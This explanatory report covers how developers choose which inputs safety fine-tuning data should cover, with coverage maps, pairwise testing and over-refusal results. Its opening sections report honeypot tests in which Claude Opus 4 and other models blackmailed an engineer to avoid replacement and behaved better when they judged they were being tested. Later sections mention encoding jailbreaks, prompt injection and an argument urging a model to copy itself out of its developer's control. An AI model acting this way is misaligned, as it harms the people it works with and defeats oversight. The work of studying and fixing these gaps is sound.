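# Deciding which inputs safety fine-tuning data must cover

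## What safety fine-tuning data is and how gaps in it cause failures

Safety fine-tuning trains a language model, by example or by reward, to behave safely. It comes after pretraining, which Anthropic's *Persona selection model* describes as training a model to predict how documents such as news articles, code and forum conversations continue. Safety fine-tuning uses much less data. The data consist of requests that users might send, each with a good answer or a way of scoring the model's answers. No dataset can include every kind of request, so the people who build it have to choose which kinds to include and hope that the model extends what it learned to the rest.

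That hope failed with Claude 4, a family of models that Anthropic released in May 2025. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chats with a user in which the model called no tools, meaning functions that let it send an email or run a program. It did well on requests of that sort. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), Claude Opus 4, the larger model, gave harmless replies to 98.43% of tens of thousands of plainly harmful single requests, and it refused only 0.07% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects.

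Anthropic also had Claude Opus 4 act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to the company's emails. Some emails implied that the company would soon replace the model with another AI system, and others implied that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. Anthropic used the system prompt (the standing instructions at the top of an interaction) to tell the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. The model threatened to reveal the affair in 84% of runs even when the emails described the new system as more capable and sharing its values.

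### What a honeypot evaluation measures

A test of this kind, called a honeypot evaluation, gives the model a tempting chance to misbehave and counts how often the model takes it. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* ran such scenarios on 16 models from several developers. The researchers closed off honest alternatives by, for instance, having the emails imply that colleagues had already tried to change the executive's mind and that the rest of the board was out of reach. This left blackmail or acceptance, which makes the results easy to count and compare between models. When the company's plans also conflicted with the model's assigned goal, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in 80% and its GPT-4o in 15%.

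In the control condition, the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict of goals. No model blackmailed anyone, and in the parallel test of corporate espionage, only one run of one model leaked a document. The pressure in the scenario therefore produced the behavior. The 96% rate is also not an estimate of how often models would misbehave in ordinary use, because the researchers had repeatedly revised the prompts to make two Claude models misbehave, and Anthropic knew of no such misbehavior in a real deployment.

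A model may also behave differently when it judges that the scenario is a test. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment. It blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real and in 6.5% of the runs where it stated that it was in a test. A low rate of misbehavior on a honeypot can therefore mean that the model behaves well or that it recognizes tests, and the model's statements about its situation are weak evidence for either explanation.

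### Anthropic's diagnosis

Kutasov and colleagues began with three hypotheses about Claude 4:

- The safety training itself rewarded the behavior by accident.
- Bad habits spilled over from other training, such as training for capabilities.
- The safety data had a gap, so the model never properly learned how to act in such scenarios and reverted to what it had picked up in pretraining.

They now think the gap is largely responsible. Part of their evidence comes from giving a smaller Claude model further safety training with rewards. If the safety rewards had favored blackmail, this training should have made the model less aligned, but alignment improved, even in the baseline version that had no special preparation. With the old kind of data, however, the improvement was small. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, reports that misconduct fell only slightly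 and leveled off early in a scaled-down run of the safety pipeline. This is roughly what one would expect from training that encourages the right behavior but rarely includes the relevant inputs.

Kutasov and colleagues also changed one part of the training at a time. Better safety examples reduced misconduct. Document training, which is further training on article-like or story-like texts about how an AI behaves, also reduced it with the later fine-tuning unchanged.

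This evidence is good but indirect, because a remedy can work even if its absence didn't cause the problem. The further training also used only environments aimed at harmlessness, so its results are better evidence about the safety rewards than about spillover from capability training. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) provides some outside evidence on spillover. Researchers trained tool-using models for safety and then for helpfulness, and 84% of the safety gains survived, though they had expected safety to collapse, as earlier work on chat models suggested it might. Spillover in this experiment was therefore real but small. Helpfulness training differs from Anthropic's capability training, so this result makes the spillover hypothesis less likely for Claude 4 but doesn't rule it out.

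*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) cites another example of the split between chat and tools, an experiment in which standard training on human preferences made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in tasks where it acted as an agent. According to the paper, it is still unclear how large this difference usually is.

Claude Opus 4's fine-tuning data had a second gap. Early versions of the model readily followed harmful system prompts, and almost always complied when told to run a deceptive product, such as a medical app selling sham remedies. Anthropic investigated and found that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts. The omission resembles an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of the data to see what that part contributed. But it doesn't isolate the dataset's effect, because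 Anthropic doubted that the omission was the sole cause and needed several other changes to bring compliance back down to the level of earlier Claude models.

### Why a gap does not leave the model neutral

Where safety data are missing, the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining. According to Kutasov and colleagues, Claude 4 treated the blackmail scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way stories about AI tend to go, probably drawing on science fiction. They also varied the AI's name in a honeypot that tested for research sabotage. Misconduct was much more frequent when the AI had a name other than Claude, though it was still frequent when the AI was called Claude. Safety training seems to have tied good behavior to one particular character, and only imperfectly.

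This fits the wider theory in *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) that a model learns to simulate many different characters in pretraining, and that later training draws out and refines one of them, the assistant. An input unlike anything in the safety data may then bring out another character, or a less refined version of the assistant. The theory is still a hypothesis, but if it is right, the same gap in the data may be harmless in one model and dangerous in another, depending on what each learned before fine-tuning.

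### Where the inputs and the target behavior come from

Developers teach safe behavior by three main methods, usually in combination.

**Supervised fine-tuning** trains the model to reproduce demonstrations, each of which pairs a request with a good response. *A Survey of Large Language Models in Discipline-specific Research* (2025) notes that people or another model can write these demonstrations. The response shows the target behavior, which may be a refusal for a harmful request or a useful answer for a harmless one.

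In **preference training**, annotators see two answers to the same request and choose the better one. Developers often use these choices to train a reward model to score answers (*Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on the pairs without a separate reward model. Models usually generate the answers. For the safety data in *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), the model being trained answered each harmful prompt three times. When the answers included both a refusal and an unsafe reply, the prompt yielded a pair with the refusal as the preferred answer and the unsafe reply as the rejected one.

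Reinforcement learning needs only requests and a scoring rule, since the model writes the answers during training. The scoring rule defines the target behavior. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple rule in which a second model grades each response. The reward rises with helpfulness for harmless requests and falls with the amount of assistance given for harmful ones. For harmful requests, the final answer carries three quarters of the weight and any visible reasoning carries one quarter.

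In all of these methods the developer chooses the requests, so all of them can leave gaps. Safety data also has to share limited room in the training set with data for everything else a model must learn. The published recipe for Olmo 3, an open model, has about 2.1 million supervised examples and 150,000 preference pairs, and *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces the breakdown. One safety dataset in it, CoCoNot, supplies 10,957 of the supervised examples, about half a percent.

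### The basic terms, with an example

Suppose a health service wants an assistant that answers patients' questions about medicines, symptoms or appointments. It should answer in English or Swahili, either in plain chat or by using a tool to look things up in patient records. The figures in this example are invented.

The *input distribution* is the range of inputs the assistant receives and how often each kind occurs. Perhaps 60% of messages are English chats and only 1% are Swahili questions about medicines that need the records. Each combination of subject, language and format is a *slice*, so three subjects, two languages and two formats make twelve slices. *Coverage* is the share of relevant slices that the training data represent adequately. If the safety data include every subject in both languages but only as plain chat, coverage is six out of twelve. Claude 4's data had much the same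 gap. They looked varied, but they varied in subject and hardly at all in format.

A Swahili question that requires the records is then *out-of-distribution*, meaning it differs from the training data in a way that may matter. Here the format is new, though the language and subject are familiar.

If the assistant unsafely answers 30 of 200 harmful requests from the Swahili slice, such as attempts to obtain another patient's prescriptions, its *attack success rate* there is 15%. If the developers then add only more English chat examples and the rate falls to 9%, the six-point drop is *transfer*, an improvement in one slice caused by training on another.

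*Over-refusal* is the opposite error, refusing harmless requests. To measure it, the developers write *matched benign requests*, worded like the harmful ones but innocent, such as a patient asking for their own prescriptions. If the assistant refuses 12 of 200, the over-refusal rate is 6%. The developers need this rate as well as the attack success rate, because an assistant that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. A gap in the data can also cause over-refusal. *How I Aligned Your Model* includes harmless one-sentence tasks in its safety data because otherwise almost all the short requests would be paired with refusals, and a model could learn to refuse requests because they are short.

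An attack success rate also depends on the requests in the test and on who judges the answers. Latif and colleagues ran the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on two public sets of harmful requests after each stage of its training:

| Stage of Olmo 3 Instruct | Unsafe answers, SORRY-Bench | Unsafe answers, AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 3.0% | 4.8% |
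| After DPO and reinforcement learning | 3.9% | 9.8% |

The finished model looks more than twice as unsafe on one set as on the other. On both sets, it is somewhat less safe than it was after supervised fine-tuning alone, so later stages of training can undo part of the safety gained in an earlier one.

### Mismatched generalization

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) described the general pattern three years before the Claude 4 diagnosis and named it mismatched generalization. Pretraining uses a larger and more diverse body of text than safety training does, so a model acquires abilities that work on inputs safety training did not cover. On those inputs, the model responds competently but without the safe behavior.

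Wei and colleagues drew their evidence from jailbreaks, inputs that people design to get around safety training. On 32 harmful requests stated plainly, GPT-4 answered 3% unsafely and Claude v1.3 none. When the same requests were written in an unusual text encoding, the rates rose to 34% and 38%. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo stayed at 3%, mostly because it could not read the encoding. GPT-4 had gained an ability that its safety training did not cover. Wei and colleagues concluded that larger models and more data would not solve the problem by themselves, and that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. Those models are long out of date, but the same kind of gap can cause failures even without an attacker. Claude 4 could use tools, but its safety data hardly included them, and it failed on an ordinary email task.

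Recent work suggests the mismatch persists. *aiXamine* (2026) found that even leading models are much safer in some categories of harm than in others. It compares current safety training to overfitting, in which a model learns its training cases too closely. The link to training data is an interpretation, because the study tested models from the outside.

Experiments in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) suggest why safety training can fail on new tasks. Researchers trained student models to imitate either a safe or an unsafe teacher, in simulated drone flight and in office tasks for a language model. The two teachers were about equally easy to imitate on the training tasks, but the safe one was considerably harder to imitate on new tasks. If this holds generally, a dataset that covers enough tasks to teach a skill may not cover enough to teach how to use it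 safely.

One way to respond to a gap is to add data for the missing slice. The effect is easy to measure, but the number of slices grows quickly. Ten more languages would take the health assistant from twelve slices to 72. Filling one slice can also leave neighboring ones exposed. Claude v1.3 refused every role-play attack that Wei and colleagues tried, probably because Anthropic had trained it against them, but other kinds of attack still worked. The other way is to train on data that teaches the model something it will generalize to inputs outside the dataset. This could require far less data, but nobody can tell how far the training will generalize by reading the dataset, so it has to be tested. Anthropic has tried both, first with close imitations of the honeypots and later with material that teaches reasons and principles.

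## Listing the inputs the data could cover and finding what is missing

Developers need a list of the inputs the model may receive. Those who fill gaps one by one use it to decide what training data to write, and those who train on principles use it to decide what to test. Nobody can list every input, so developers list the ways in which inputs differ, called axes, and the values each axis can take. A combination of one value from each axis is called a slice.

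### Choosing the axes

The health service's assistant had three axes: subject, language and format. A fuller map has six, and a harmless partner for every harmful request:

| Axis | What it records | Values for the health assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Harm domain | What could go wrong, and for whom | Unsafe doses, another patient's privacy, self-harm |
| Type of decision | What the model has to decide | Whether to answer, whether to change a record without asking, whether to accept being replaced |
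| Format | How the request arrives | Single question, long conversation, records tool, scanned letter |
| Language | What the user writes in | English, Swahili, a mix of both |
| Persona | Who the user claims to be and what role the model has | Patient, relative, nurse; receptionist, triage assistant |
| Pressure | What pushes the model toward the unsafe choice | Nothing, urgency, a clever argument, a threat of replacement |
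| Matched benign request | The harmless request that looks most similar | A patient asking for their own prescriptions |

Developers then remove combinations that can't occur and count the examples in each remaining slice. *STELLAR* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing applications built on language models, removes these combinations with simple rules. For example, it drops the "type of food" value from a request for a car repair shop.

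Pressure on the model is easy to leave out of a list of inputs because it isn't a topic. But it produced the blackmail in Anthropic's tests, and a dataset could contain the same company, emails and tools without including the pressure.

Benign requests need as much thought as harmful ones. Singh, Doshi and colleagues (2026) found in *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* that forms, scanned pages and charts were the main source of false alarms for their moderation model, perhaps because such documents resemble private data. This matters for a health assistant, which will see many harmless forms.

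Causes, behavior and harms belong on separate axes. Many published lists of risks for AI agents treat prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that the agent reads) and unauthorized access as parallel categories, though prompt injection is a source of risk and unauthorized access is one of its possible results. An agent that obeys a hidden instruction and opens private files then fits both categories, and the combination may get no data of its own. *ATBench* (2026), a benchmark of agent behavior, instead uses three axes, with 8 sources of risk, 14 ways of failing and 10 kinds of harm. The axes can be hard to keep separate. *AgentDoG* (2026) adopts the same three but classes unauthorized access as a harm in one passage and as a behavior in another.

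*AgentDoG* also shows one way to turn a map into data. Its pipeline picks one value from each axis, plans a task in which that combination could arise, and has language models write out the agent's steps. In some versions the agent notices the risk and handles it safely. Quality checks discarded about 48% of the examples, for reasons such as broken tool calls or events that didn't match their labels. Developers should measure coverage after filtering, since the harder parts of the map may lose the most examples. The data was used to train a guard model, which judges the behavior of other agents, so the results don't show how an agent trained on such data would behave.

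### Where the values come from

Published hazard taxonomies are the quickest source for the harm axis. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes an industry benchmark with 12 categories: violent crime, nonviolent crime, sex-related crime, child sexual exploitation, indiscriminate weapons, self-harm, hate, sexual content, defamation, privacy, intellectual property, and specialized advice on matters such as health or law. Version 1.0 tests single text requests in US English to general-purpose chatbots, so it is little help in listing formats or languages.

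Taxonomies also differ. Singh and colleagues note that the field has no common standard for harm categories, and they added a category of their own, economic harm, to the taxonomy they adopted. *Shieldstral* (2026), which presents a safety classifier, draws on 11 taxonomies to make one with 73 narrow categories, but still describes covering every policy a customer might want as infeasible.

Merging lists doesn't help find inputs that all of them omit. *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (2026) audits 174 categories from 17 taxonomies, classifiers, benchmarks and policies. Only 15 categories concern the user's own situation, and none of those covers ongoing harm to the user by another person. A developer who combined all 17 lists would still have no obvious category for a message from a patient whose partner withholds their medicine.

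A company's policies list what it forbids, but they may omit harm that nobody intends. In the one usage policy in the audit, every category concerned the user's intent, so a wrong dose given to an honest patient would fall outside the list. In *Child Safety in Generative AI*, Kong (2026) notes a related worry that taxonomies derived from theory or regulation may miss failures in deployed systems. Kong adds that some researchers start from databases of reported incidents instead. Those databases contain real cases, but only ones that somebody noticed and reported.

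Deployment traffic shows how people phrase requests and how often each kind occurs. For an in-car assistant, Sorokin and colleagues chose styles of request by reviewing real user interactions and talking with experts at BMW. Traffic contains few examples of rare requests and none of requests to products that don't exist yet. For example, logs of ordinary chats could not have shown Anthropic what Claude would do with a company's email account.

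Product plans can fill that gap because they name the tools, languages and users a model will have at launch, but they leave out unplanned uses. Red-teamers, who attack a model on purpose, find some of these uses and learn which kinds of pressure work. But they may repeat attacks that succeeded before, and they have little reason to write ordinary requests, on which a model can also fail. Together, these sources still miss an unknown number of failures, which testers can estimate from how often they still find new ones.

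### New decisions and new contexts

Adding values to different axes can teach a model different things. In *Broadening the training set for alignment* (2026), Seth Herd distinguishes between adding new kinds of decision to the training data and adding new contexts for a decision the data already include.

Suppose an assistant has learned to refuse requests for another patient's prescriptions. The same request in Swahili or at the end of a long conversation is a new context, where the right answer stays the same and the model has to learn that the change doesn't matter. A new decision requires the developers to work out what the right answer is. Herd's examples include a user who argues convincingly that the model should copy itself out of its developer's control to prevent a disaster, and an argument that the model's real goal differs from the one in its instructions. Rewording existing examples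 would never produce these cases. The blackmail scenario was a new context for Claude 4 because it involved tools, and it probably also called for a new decision.

Varying the context has some experimental support. Herd cites work from 2016 in which researchers varied wall colors, lighting and furniture in a flight simulator, and the resulting controller flew much better in the real world. However, language models can need safety examples that closely match the style of the other fine-tuning data. In *When Style Breaks Safety* (2025), researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 10,000 instructions written as lists or poems and added 50 safety examples in various styles. Examples in other styles helped when the instructions were lists, but only examples in the same style as the instructions fully preserved the model's safety for both lists and poems.

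Herd's case for new decisions rests more on argument, and Herd says little research has tested it directly. Herd also warns that if developers train a model that reasons well to conclude that it has a certain goal, while the rest of its training rewards something else, the model may notice the conflict and resolve it in a way they don't like.

The distinction also shows why it is too coarse to call an input simply in or out of distribution. Herd explains this with a network that learns to recognize forks from pictures, and compares its training data to an island:

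- A familiar fork from an angle held out of training is on the island, and a new fork of similar design is near its edge. Herd places most current evaluations of language models about here.
- If the network trained on forks with three and five tines, a four-tined fork is in a lake, with training data on every side.
- If it trained on three to five tines, a six-tined fork is in a bay. It is familiar in every respect except one, where it lies beyond anything in the data.
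- A two-tined wooden fork, seen from below against the light, is far out to sea.

Suppose the health assistant's training conversations have either 2 or 20 turns. A conversation of 10 turns falls between the lengths in the data, and one of 60 turns falls beyond them. Deciding which patients should receive a scarce treatment is a new kind of task. All three are out-of-distribution, but it matters to say how each is new because the remedies differ. A few examples of intermediate length may be enough for the 10-turn conversation, while the 60-turn conversation needs examples at the extremes of length. For the scarce treatment, someone has to decide what good behavior would be before writing any data.

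### Covering pairs instead of slices

Even a modest map of the inputs has too many slices to fill. Ten harm domains, six formats, twelve languages and five personas make 3,600 slices (10 × 6 × 12 × 5). Filling each with 50 harmful requests and 50 matched benign ones would take 360,000 examples. CoCoNot, the safety dataset in Olmo 3's training mix, would supply about three examples per slice.

Software testers face the same growth in combinations and often respond with pairwise testing, which covers every pair of values but not every combination. According to NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, studies between 1999 and 2004 found that one or two conditions caused most software failures, and that progressively fewer failures needed three or more. For example, a program might fail only when altitude is zero and volume is below 2.2. A test suite that covers every pair will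 find that fault whatever the other settings are.

Covering all 392 pairs in the example map takes at least 120 cases. The two longest axes, domain and language, form 10 × 12 = 120 pairs, and each case can contain only one of them. This minimum is higher than the 66 cases you get by dividing 392 by six, the number of pairs in a case such as "privacy, records tool, Swahili, nurse".

No more than 120 cases are needed. One way to construct them is to number the domains *d* from 0 to 9 and the languages *l* from 0 to 11, and write one case for each of the 120 pairs. Each case gets format number (*d* + *l*) mod 6 and persona number (*d* + 2*l*) mod 5, where "mod" means the remainder after division. Every pair of values on any two axes then occurs at least once.

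Using 120 cases greatly reduces the number of examples needed, but it leaves the other 3,480 slices with no example and covers only a sixth of the 720 combinations of domain, language and format. Covering every three-way combination would take at least 720 cases.

The guarantee from pairwise coverage also depends on how developers divide the axes, as *M³-Test* (2026) points out for tests of models that answer questions about images. If "long conversation with tools" is one value on the format axis, pairwise coverage will include it in every language. If length and tool use are separate axes, the data may include long conversations in Swahili and tool use in Swahili, but no long Swahili conversations with tool use.

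Nobody appears to have shown that pairwise coverage is enough for safety training. In the closest experiment, Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) trained a network on upright handwritten digits and tested it on rotated ones (*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*). They described each image by four features and checked whether every pair of its feature values occurred in the training data. At a rotation of 15 degrees, the network recognized 96% of the images whose pairs were all covered and 81% of the others. At 45 degrees, the figures were 49% and 18%.

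Missing pairs therefore predicted errors, but covering all the pairs did not prevent errors, since the network still misread half of the covered images at 45 degrees. The correlation between coverage and accuracy also disappeared when Cody and colleagues left out one feature that changed with rotation. Coverage can look complete but fail to predict accuracy if it is measured without an important feature.

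Tests on language models are not encouraging either. Sorokin and colleagues compared ways of finding unsafe answers in six models. A method that covered combinations of four features found about as many failures as random sampling. An evolutionary search, which keeps altering the requests that came closest to causing a failure, found failures at an average of 2.2 times the rate of the best alternative. But it found fewer distinct kinds of failure on the weaker models, so the broader methods still had some use.

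Because training differs from testing, pairwise coverage could be excessive or inadequate. Some pairs may be unnecessary because safe behavior learned in English, for example, may transfer to French. But one training example may not change a model's behavior, whereas a software test has to trigger a fault only once to reveal it. *TestifAI* (2026) notes that combinatorial testing assumes failures come from interactions among a few factors, and that existing methods don't predict how those interactions affect a model. Pairwise coverage is an easy way to spread the first few hundred examples, after which developers can add the triples that traffic or red-teaming shows to be risky.

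### Measuring coverage inside the model

People chose all of these axes, and a model may divide inputs differently. In *Qwen-Scope* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team tried to find the missing categories in the model itself, using sparse autoencoders. These are small networks that learn to rebuild a model's internal activity from a large dictionary of features, using only a few features at a time. Many features respond to something recognizable, such as text in Chinese.

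The team worked with Qwen3-8B and about 65,000 features from one of its layers. The procedure had four steps:

1. They ran a sample of WildJailbreak, a public set of harmful and harmless requests, through the model. A feature counted as covered if at least one example activated it.
2. A judge model read a short description of each feature and scored its relevance to safety training. Features above a threshold became targets.
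3. For targets that no example had activated, a language model wrote a plain request from the description, some disguised versions of it, and suitable answers. Harmful requests got refusals and harmless ones got help.
4. The team kept a new example only if it activated the feature it was meant to reach.

Coverage is then the share of target features that at least one example in the dataset activates. Coverage rose slowly as the team drew more examples at random from WildJailbreak, especially once most of the remaining features were rare. Synthetic safety requests written without targets also left many features uncovered. The same number of targeted examples covered 99.74% of the features. That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the fourth step discards any example that misses its target.

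The more useful test is whether a model trained on the data behaves better. The team fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 50,000 general examples plus various safety sets, and tested it on WildJailbreak's harmful and harmless test requests:

| Safety examples added | Attack success rate | Over-refusal | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 3.5% | 61.75% |
| 8,000 existing | 22.0% | 34.5% | 71.75% |
| 4,000 existing, 4,000 untargeted synthetic | 20.0% | 36.0% | 72.00% |
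| 4,000 existing, 4,000 feature-targeted | 24.0% | 20.5% | 77.75% |
| 120,000 existing | 21.0% | 21.5% | 78.75% |

With 8,000 examples, targeting missing features raised accuracy by six points, nearly to the level reached with a set fifteen times as large. But accuracy gives equal weight to refusing harmless requests and complying with harmful ones, and the whole gain came from fewer refusals of harmless requests. The attack success rate was slightly higher than with either of the other 8,000-example sets. Filling in the missing features seems to have taught the model to better distinguish harmless from harmful requests, without making it refuse more of the harmful ones.

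Some of the difference may be chance, since over-refusal rose to 43.0% with 40,000 existing examples before falling again at 120,000. The test requests came from the same collection as the training data, so the experiment doesn't show whether feature coverage helps with new formats or new decisions. A feature also counts as covered after a single activation, however weak. The method is best used alongside a list made by people. It can reveal topics the list left out, but only if the model already represents them and the judge recognizes them as relevant.

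### A sample gap table

A single table can hold the results. This one, for the health assistant, uses invented figures and counts distinct situations separately from examples.

| Slice | Source | Harmful examples (distinct situations) | Matched benign | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines, English, chat | Traffic | 900 (310) | 280 | Nothing urgent |
| Medicines, Swahili, records tool | Traffic | 0 (0) | 0 | The whole slice |
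| Another patient's records, English, user claims to be a relative | Product plan | 240 (12) | 60 | Variety |
| Self-harm, English, 40-turn conversation | Red-teaming | 35 (30) | 2 | Benign requests |
| Partner withholds the user's medicine, English, chat | Incident report | 0 (0) | 0 | A decision about what good help looks like |
| Scanned letter with hidden instructions, records tool | Product plan | 50 (45) | 0 | Ordinary scanned letters |

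The 240 examples in the third row describe only 12 situations. Counting duplicates as variety is probably the easiest mistake to make, especially when a language model writes the data. Zeming Wei, Zhixin Zhang and colleagues (2026) note that harmful prompts written by language models tend to be redundant. Their method, *RACC*, measures how well a test set covers safety concepts inside a model, and they require that near-copies and harmless prompts leave the coverage score unchanged. Sorokin and colleagues score requests for similarity in meaning and drop any that score above 0.8.

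*FVH-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for image generators, addresses the same problem when planning new test cases. It tells the planning model to distinguish a combination that is missing altogether from one that is present but has too few kinds of situation. Changing only the names or wording doesn't count as a new situation. It also warns the model that a scenario missing from the summaries it has seen may still exist elsewhere in the dataset.

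Another bad sign is a coverage score that keeps rising while testers find no new kinds of failure. *M³-Test* cites evidence that this can happen with measures of activity inside neural networks, so it judges a set of tests by the failures they expose. If new incidents repeatedly fit none of the map's rows, the map is missing an axis or a value, and adding examples to the existing rows won't fix that.

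Building the training data and the tests from one taxonomy is also risky, because anything the taxonomy omits will be missing from both. *Shieldstral* uses a separate taxonomy for testing, with 52 narrow categories arranged differently from those in training, and uses different language models to write the test examples.

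## How much safety data to use and how to divide it

A gap table shows which slices need data but not how many examples each should get. Every safety example takes up room in the training set, and too many can make a model refuse harmless requests. Developers therefore need to know how quickly failures fall as they add data, and which slices would benefit most from more examples.

### Hundreds of examples are enough for plain requests

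Much later work builds on an experiment by Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, an open model from Meta, on 20,000 general instructions from the public Alpaca dataset plus 100 to 2,000 safety examples. The safety examples were harmful requests written by red-teamers, with answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo that were mostly refusals. Without any safety examples, the model answered 44 of 50 malicious instructions unsafely. Harmfulness scores began to fall with 100 examples and fell substantially with 500 to 1,000. Scores on reading and reasoning tests hardly changed.

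Lu, Sinha and Varakantham (2024), in *Semantic Loss Guided Data Efficient Supervised Fine Tuning for Safe Responses*, repeated this kind of training and counted harmful answers to 518 harmful requests. They also tried a method that needs no safe answers. It trains on harmful answers, with a penalty that pushes the model's predictions away from them in meaning. The percentages below combine their four test sets:

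| Safety examples | LLaMA 7B, safe answers | LLaMA 7B, penalty | LLaMA 13B, safe answers | LLaMA 13B, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15.4% | 1.0% | 14.5% | 1.2% |
| 300 | 9.7% | 0.8% | 3.1% | 0.6% |
| 500 | 5.2% | 0.2% | 1.7% | 0.2% |
| 1,000 | 2.7% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.6% |

Increasing the number of examples with safe answers from 100 to 500 eliminated 53 of the smaller model's 80 harmful answers, and adding another 500 eliminated only 13 more. The penalty method did better with 100 examples than the standard method with 500, so the number of examples a developer needs depends heavily on the training method.

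The amount of safety data needed also depends on the type of input. With 100 safe answers, the 7B model failed on 4% of general malicious instructions but on 39% of requests for hateful text. With 1,000, the rates were 2% and 6%. A single curve for the whole dataset would not have shown that the requests for hateful text needed far more data.

*Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (An, Kim and Kim, 2024) suggests that so few examples are enough because pretraining has already taught models to recognize harmful requests, so fine-tuning mainly has to supply the response. Its models were trained on answers alone, without the requests that had prompted them. The data contained 1,000 ordinary answers and 100, 200 or 500 refusals that explained which safety rule applied. These models refused harmful requests almost as often as models trained on requests paired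 with answers, although they needed more refusals in the training data. If the explanation is right, a few hundred examples will be enough only where the model already recognizes the danger.

Jailbreaks are harder for models to refuse than plainly harmful requests. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) fine-tuned four open models on 1,024 general examples and 256 safety examples. When the safety answers contained both a refusal and an explanation, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 2% of the plainly harmful requests in each of two test sets, but with an average of 21% of requests on four harder benchmarks, which include jailbreaks.

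More data seems to keep helping against jailbreaks. In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with DPO on larger and larger sets of preference pairs, and tested it with a jailbreak that tells the model not to refuse. The attack success rate generally kept falling as the sets grew, and carefully filtered pairs worked better than the original ones. Guan and colleagues repeated only the smallest runs, with 100 and 200 pairs, so the results for larger sets are less certain.

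Later training can also undo the effect of safety data. Averaged over three models, DPO cut the success rate of another jailbreak from 41% to 3%, but further fine-tuning on harmless general instructions raised it to 44%. The rate was still lower than the 74% for models that had the general fine-tuning without DPO, but a developer who measured only the first drop would have badly overestimated how much the safety data helped.

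Counts of safety examples don't transfer easily from one experiment to another. Bianchi and colleagues' 500 examples made up about 2% of the training set, while Kim and Kim's 256 made up 20%. Bianchi and colleagues also kept the general data fixed at 20,000 examples, so the number of safety examples and their share rose together, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

### Over-refusal as a cost of more data

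Bianchi and colleagues also tested their models on 50 harmless requests from XSTest, such as how to kill weeds, that resemble harmful ones. The model trained on 2,000 safety examples gave overcautious answers to more than half of these requests. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) also reports that adding more safety examples brought smaller gains in safety and more over-refusal. Small, carefully selected samples gave a better balance.

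Kim and Kim looked for the cause in the answers. A typical safety answer begins with a stock refusal and then explains what is wrong with the request. They made three versions of each answer, one with only the refusal, one with only the explanation, and one with both. They then increased the number of safety examples from 256 to 2,048. The table shows Llama-3.1-8B's over-refusal on XSTest's harmless requests, where partial refusals and overcautious answers count as refusals:

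| Safety examples | Refusal only | Explanation only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 52% | 29% | 61% |
| 512 | 68% | 25% | 63% |
| 1,024 | 76% | 29% | 64% |
| 2,048 | 84% | 30% | 65% |

Over-refusal rose steeply when the answers contained only refusals, but hardly changed when they contained only explanations. The explanations also kept the model safe. With 2,048 examples, it complied with at most 2% of the requests in either plainly harmful test set, whichever version of the answers it was trained on.

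Some models trained only on explanations still refused more harmless requests as the safety data grew. Between 256 and 2,048 examples, over-refusal rose from 35% to 46% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 32% to 40% for Gemma-2-9B. At 512 examples, the explanation-only versions of Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B also complied with 12% and 11% of one harmful test set, compared with 3% and 6% when the answers had both parts.

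The stock refusal seems to teach the model to react to individual words. To test this, Kim and Kim took 256 explanation-only examples and added a refusal to the roughly 51 that contained one chosen word. When the word was "shoot", compliance with harmless requests containing it fell from 88% to 72%, while compliance for "drug" and "steal" stayed the same. The effect was less specific to the chosen word for "money", where compliance fell from 60% to 36% when "money" was chosen, but also fell to 42% when any of the other words was chosen.

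The wording and order of refusal responses also affect over-refusal. Replacing the fixed refusal with 15 variants cut Llama's over-refusal from 61% to 45%, and moving the fixed refusal to the end of the answer cut it to 40%. *Think Before Refusal* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger effect from placing reasoning about the request before the refusal, using just 200 safety examples and 1,800 general ones. For Llama-2-70B, reasoning written by GPT-4 cut over-refusal on XSTest from 36% to 4%, and the model was just as safe on both harmful test sets.

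Lu and colleagues, by contrast, concluded that refusals in the data don't cause over-refusal. Their penalty method used no refusals, yet over-refusal still rose as the model became safer, along the same curve as for a model trained on safe answers. The two findings may be compatible. The penalty trains a model to avoid certain answers without showing it what is wrong with the request, so the model can still learn to react to words such as "kill". An explanation gives the model a better basis for judging the request. In any case, Kim and Kim's experiment shows that models can be about equally safe on plain requests and differ greatly in over-refusal, so the trade-off between safety and over-refusal isn't fixed.

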